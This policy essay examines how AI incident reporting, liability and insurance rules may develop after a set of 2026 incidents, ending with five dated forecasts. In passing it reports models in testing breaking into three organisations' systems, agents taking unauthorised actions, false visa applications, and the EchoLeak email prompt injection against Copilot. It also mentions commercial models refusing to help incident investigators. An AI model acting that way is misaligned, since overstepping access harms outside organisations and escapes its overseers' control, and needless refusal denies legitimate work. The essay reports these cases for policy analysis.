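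The bills in Congress also offer more in return for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a month before the Hugging Face breach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want to override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe model. That could be a real exchange, unlike many of the old breach bills, which would have replaced strong state laws with a weaker national one. Some Californians in Congress already favour a federal approach. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said Washington was the better place to regulate.

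An agency's existing legal powers predict its speed better than the branch of government it belongs to. The idea that executives act in weeks comes mostly from the TSA's pipeline order, which took 20 days because the agency already had emergency powers. Biden's order after SolarWinds took 150 days, and CISA's reporting rule is still unfinished after more than four years. In 2026 Newsom's order, the White House accord and the federal incident practices came within 64 to about 90 days, but none of them can bind a developer.

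### Old laws, old triggers

When the FTC acted against Path over its users' address books, it could fine the company only because the app had also collected children's data. The 2026 cases look similar, since the FTC must show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, and California's suit seeks penalties that the legislature designed for ordinary businesses.

Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies responsible for governing AI in the jurisdictions they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Duties to report incidents usually ran through existing channels, so they fell on companies those channels already covered, such as online platforms and supervised firms, and rarely on model developers. Bans applied to how people use a system nearly four times as often as to what the system can do, so officials often have to wait for harm before they can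 act.

Bommasani and colleagues see an advantage in this, because existing regulators could use the powers they already have to deal with many problems found through incident reports. That is probably true of an AI tool that harms hospital patients, since a health regulator already exists, but it was not true of Hugging Face, where no regulator clearly had jurisdiction. Either way, reading the statute behind an agency's action is the best way to forecast the remedy.

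### Shared responsibility for AI services

Cloud providers divided security work between themselves and their customers, and they are now doing the same for AI. Microsoft divides the work into three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. A customer who buys a finished assistant is responsible mainly for use, while one who builds an application on a hosted model also takes on much of the application layer. AWS sorts customers into five groups, from those whose staff use a public chatbot to those who train their own models, and gives each group more to secure than the one before. It has since published a second scheme for agents, with tighter controls for agents that have more freedom to act.

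Standards bodies have been less specific about who does what. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, calls for responsibilities to be allocated among an organisation, its suppliers and its customers, but largely lets them decide how. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, does assign each control in its AI framework to one or more parties, such as the cloud provider, the model provider, the application builder or the customer.

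*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information, and its ability to respond. Contributors include Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and the Cloud Security Alliance. Cloud providers' original division of responsibility mostly ignored access to information, but a customer cannot answer for events it has no means of seeing. The State Department noticed forged logins in 2023 only because it paid Microsoft for fuller logs.

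One of the 2026 incidents shows how a division of responsibility can fail between two expert parties. Anthropic ran its security tests with an outside laboratory, Irregular. According to Ivezic (2026), in *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*, a misunderstanding between them left the test environment connected to the internet, and neither noticed. The models then got into three organisations' systems, the first in April. Anthropic found out in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its records. If Anthropic and a specialist laboratory could each misjudge what the other had done, ordinary businesses that buy AI services will make the same mistake.

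The EU has written part of the division into law. The AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or model, from a deployer, which uses a system in its work. Its main duties along the supply chain are:

- A developer of a general-purpose model must give technical documentation to companies that build on it.
- A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system, changes it substantially or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then normally help with information and access.
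- Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give.
- A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents.

The provider of a high-risk system must then report to the authorities within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise (Sidhu et al.). But the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028, and most office assistants and coding agents are not in a high-risk category. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the Act does not specify whether logs must record an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or tasks it hands to other agents.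 Six months of logs may also be too little to catch an attacker who corrupts an agent gradually.

### When an agent acts through a customer's account

If an employee asks an AI agent to tidy up a sales database, and the agent deletes half the records or logs in to another company's system, only the employee's name may appear in the logs because the agent used the employee's login. Under the way cloud providers divide responsibility, the customer is responsible for access, and therefore for the damage.

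There is a case for that result, since the customer decided what the agent could reach, just as Capital One decided what its firewall could read. But Capital One's firewall only carried out the intruder's commands, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. A customer can limit an agent's permissions but cannot easily tell whether it tends to work around restrictions. The developer trained and tested the model, so it is much better placed to know.

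Sometimes the customer has little control even over who directs the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues list several flaws in agents and assistants, including EchoLeak, which let an attacker extract data through Microsoft's Copilot by sending a specially written email. A customer could not reasonably have prevented that by training its staff, and Microsoft had to fix it.

Courts and legislatures have only partly settled who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously, but a judge must still divide the blame between the developer and the customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund, so companies may be liable for what their public AI systems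 say.

A website's owner may also object to an agent using the site. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged in to Amazon with customers' accounts. Amazon argued that it had not authorised the agent. Perplexity said the agent was acting for the customer and had the same rights as the customer. If Amazon's view prevails, a customer's permission will not be enough to make an agent's actions lawful.

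A fair division would hold customers responsible for what they knowingly allowed, developers for cases where an agent gets around a limit or lets an outsider take it over, and the company that built the application for its default permissions. This only works if logs separate the agent's actions from the person's.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that deploy AI, because a developer that releases a model for anyone to download often cannot see how people use it. They also think laws should consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. New York's law instead selects models partly by the computing power used to train them, so it misses a small model with dangerous permissions.

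In cloud computing, AWS took about five years to make its safer metadata service compulsory, and then only on new types of machine. Compulsory safeguards for AI agents may also take years, although the agents' developers already face more investigations than AWS did after the Capital One breach.

### Where the comparison with security breaches fails

Most security rules are designed for attacks by outsiders, with the system's operator as the victim. In the 2026 cases, the AI system was the intruder. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious people, from safety, which protects other people from the system. Security reports need details about the attacker, such as methods and likely identity, but a report on the Hugging Face incident needed details of the developer's own instructions, safeguards and monitoring. The developer has the best evidence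 but may not want to share it, because it also has the most to lose.

In some AI incidents, a breach-notification law would have no one to protect. Claude's incomplete visa applications, for example, exposed no one's records, and the State Department needed to know only that the applications were false. Laws for such cases should require the developer to warn the affected organisation, rather than send breach letters to individuals.

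Product and breach laws mostly apply to systems already in use, but many of the 2026 incidents happened while developers were testing models. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people across ten test runs. Researchers also overlook the testing stage. Sidhu and colleagues, for instance, limit their monitoring proposals to systems that companies have already deployed.

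Breach notification laws apply to almost every business, while SB 53 covers a handful of developers. A regulator can know each of them by name and visit them, much as Apple could reach every app developer through its store. But confidentiality is hard to promise when a report has only five or six possible sources, and each company has the money to lobby against a rule aimed at it. The number of developers may also grow. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

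California passed the first breach notification law in 2002 in response to a breach, but AI incident reporting laws were in place before the 2026 incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted two jurisdictions with such laws in July 2025, China and the EU, and California followed that September. Because the 2026 incidents tested existing laws, the most likely result is an amendment. In the older cases, amendments usually passed sooner than new statutes, though there were only three.

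National security agencies are also more involved than they were in the early years of breach law. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine models up to 30 days before release. Since October, a senior defence official has led the design of federal incident reporting. Some federal decisions about AI may therefore never appear in a public document, which would make them hard to forecast and the forecasts even harder to score.

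### Whether AI policy should learn from cybersecurity

Ivezic, a security consultant, makes a good case that it should. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee that they could take down the internet in about half an hour. Software companies argued then that only they should decide when to disclose flaws in their products. Over the next two decades, the industry gained outside testers, shared lists of flaws, and legal protection for researchers who report them. These changes didn't make software safe, but companies were no longer the only judges of their own products.

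Companies that had passed their card security assessments still suffered major breaches, so the body behind PCI DSS tightened its oversight of assessors. California and Illinois are about to rely on outside AI assessors and may need to do the same. Hugging Face staff ran into a problem familiar to security researchers when they gave records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the staff used a Chinese open model instead. Security researchers have partial legal protections for handling dangerous material, and AI companies could similarly agree on a way to recognise investigators in an emergency.

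Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American fields, including aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. Systems designed to help an industry learn seldom also punished those responsible for incidents, because people who fear a fine report less. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. AI developers have no comparable protection, and California is already using OpenAI's disclosures against it in court.

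A reporting duty also can't expose an incident that nobody has noticed, as Ivezic concedes. Anthropic did not know for months that its models had entered other organisations' systems, so a 24-hour deadline would not have helped. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. In 2002, California required companies to report intrusions but not to look for them, and if lawmakers copy only the notification laws, they will leave the same gap.

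Cyber insurance is the best evidence against relying on the market to fill that gap. After 2002, breach notification laws led to lawsuits, which led companies to buy insurance. One 2015 study put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), officials at a 2012 government meeting hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them, as they do for smoke detectors.

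Cyber insurers never managed to assess their customers' security reliably. They relied on questionnaires, which could show whether a company used encryption but not whether it did so properly. Most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower them. Some avoided collecting detailed records because people suing their customers might obtain them. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that AI needs rules set in advance because insurers will find AI risks even harder to assess.

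The insurers' defenders are partly right, because insurers may be able to spread a simple protection that everyone already recognises. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making a second login step standard practice in the 2010s. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff on the Institute for Law & AI's blog describes several start-ups that help insurers price AI risk, though its author works for one of them. But insurers have been much worse at checking whether companies use protections well, and there is no agreed equivalent of the second login step for AI agents yet.

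CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives a reason to expect AI insurance to develop slowly. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' protections. By one assessment, generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk, and meets five others only with difficulty. Insurance is therefore unlikely to replace legislation within any current forecast period.

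RAND looked at how other industries enforce their rules and outlined three possible systems for AI security: government standards for high-risk developers, a government programme to approve AI suppliers for federal use, and an industry body that certifies companies. The approval programme would resemble FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services. It would be the quickest to start because the government can set conditions on what it buys. FedRAMP began without a breach or a new statute, and an AI version might too.

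### Five forecasts

Few people seem to have published forecasts of the rules that would follow AI incidents. The clearest success was a forecast about states imitating each other. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, predicted that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would make it easier for Governor Kathy Hochul to sign New York's RAISE Act, and suggested that the two laws might become more alike. Hochul signed the act that December, and its final version adopted California's definition. Bracy, in *AI risks are here*, asks what "shock event" would force governments to regulate more. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House report predicting that meaningful global coordination will come only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions. The 2026 incidents crossed borders but caused too little harm to test that prediction.

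The forecasts below apply these patterns to the next year or so, and their probabilities are judgements, not calculations. California's new governor takes office in January 2027, and a change of governor ended the state's deadlock over breach notices in 2011. A new Congress also begins that month, and the previous one's unfinished bills expire. The FTC settled with Path about a year after the story broke, and Equifax settled 22 months after its breach became public. By the end of 2027, 17 months will have passed since the Hugging Face breach became public.

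The forecasts are not independent. A federal law that overrides state AI laws would prove the second wrong if it included a reporting duty, and could easily make the first and third wrong too. If an AI incident killed people, all the lags seen in earlier platform shifts would be a poor guide.

| Forecast | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 October 2027, California enacts a law that makes an AI model's intrusion into another organisation's systems reportable even if nobody is hurt | 65% | The governor's deadline for signing bills passes with no such law |
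| By 31 December 2027, Congress has not enacted a general duty for AI developers to report incidents to a federal body | 75% | The president signs a statute containing one |
| By 31 December 2027, at least one state besides California, New York and Illinois requires frontier developers to report safety incidents | 70% | No fourth state has enacted such a law by that date |
| By 31 December 2027, an American developer is under a court order or settlement over a 2026 incident, based on consumer protection or unfair competition law | 55% | No such order or settlement exists, or the first one rests on a law written for AI |
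| By 31 December 2027, the federal incident practices of October 2026 are still voluntary for developers | 65% | A federal rule, directive or standard contract clause makes developers follow them |
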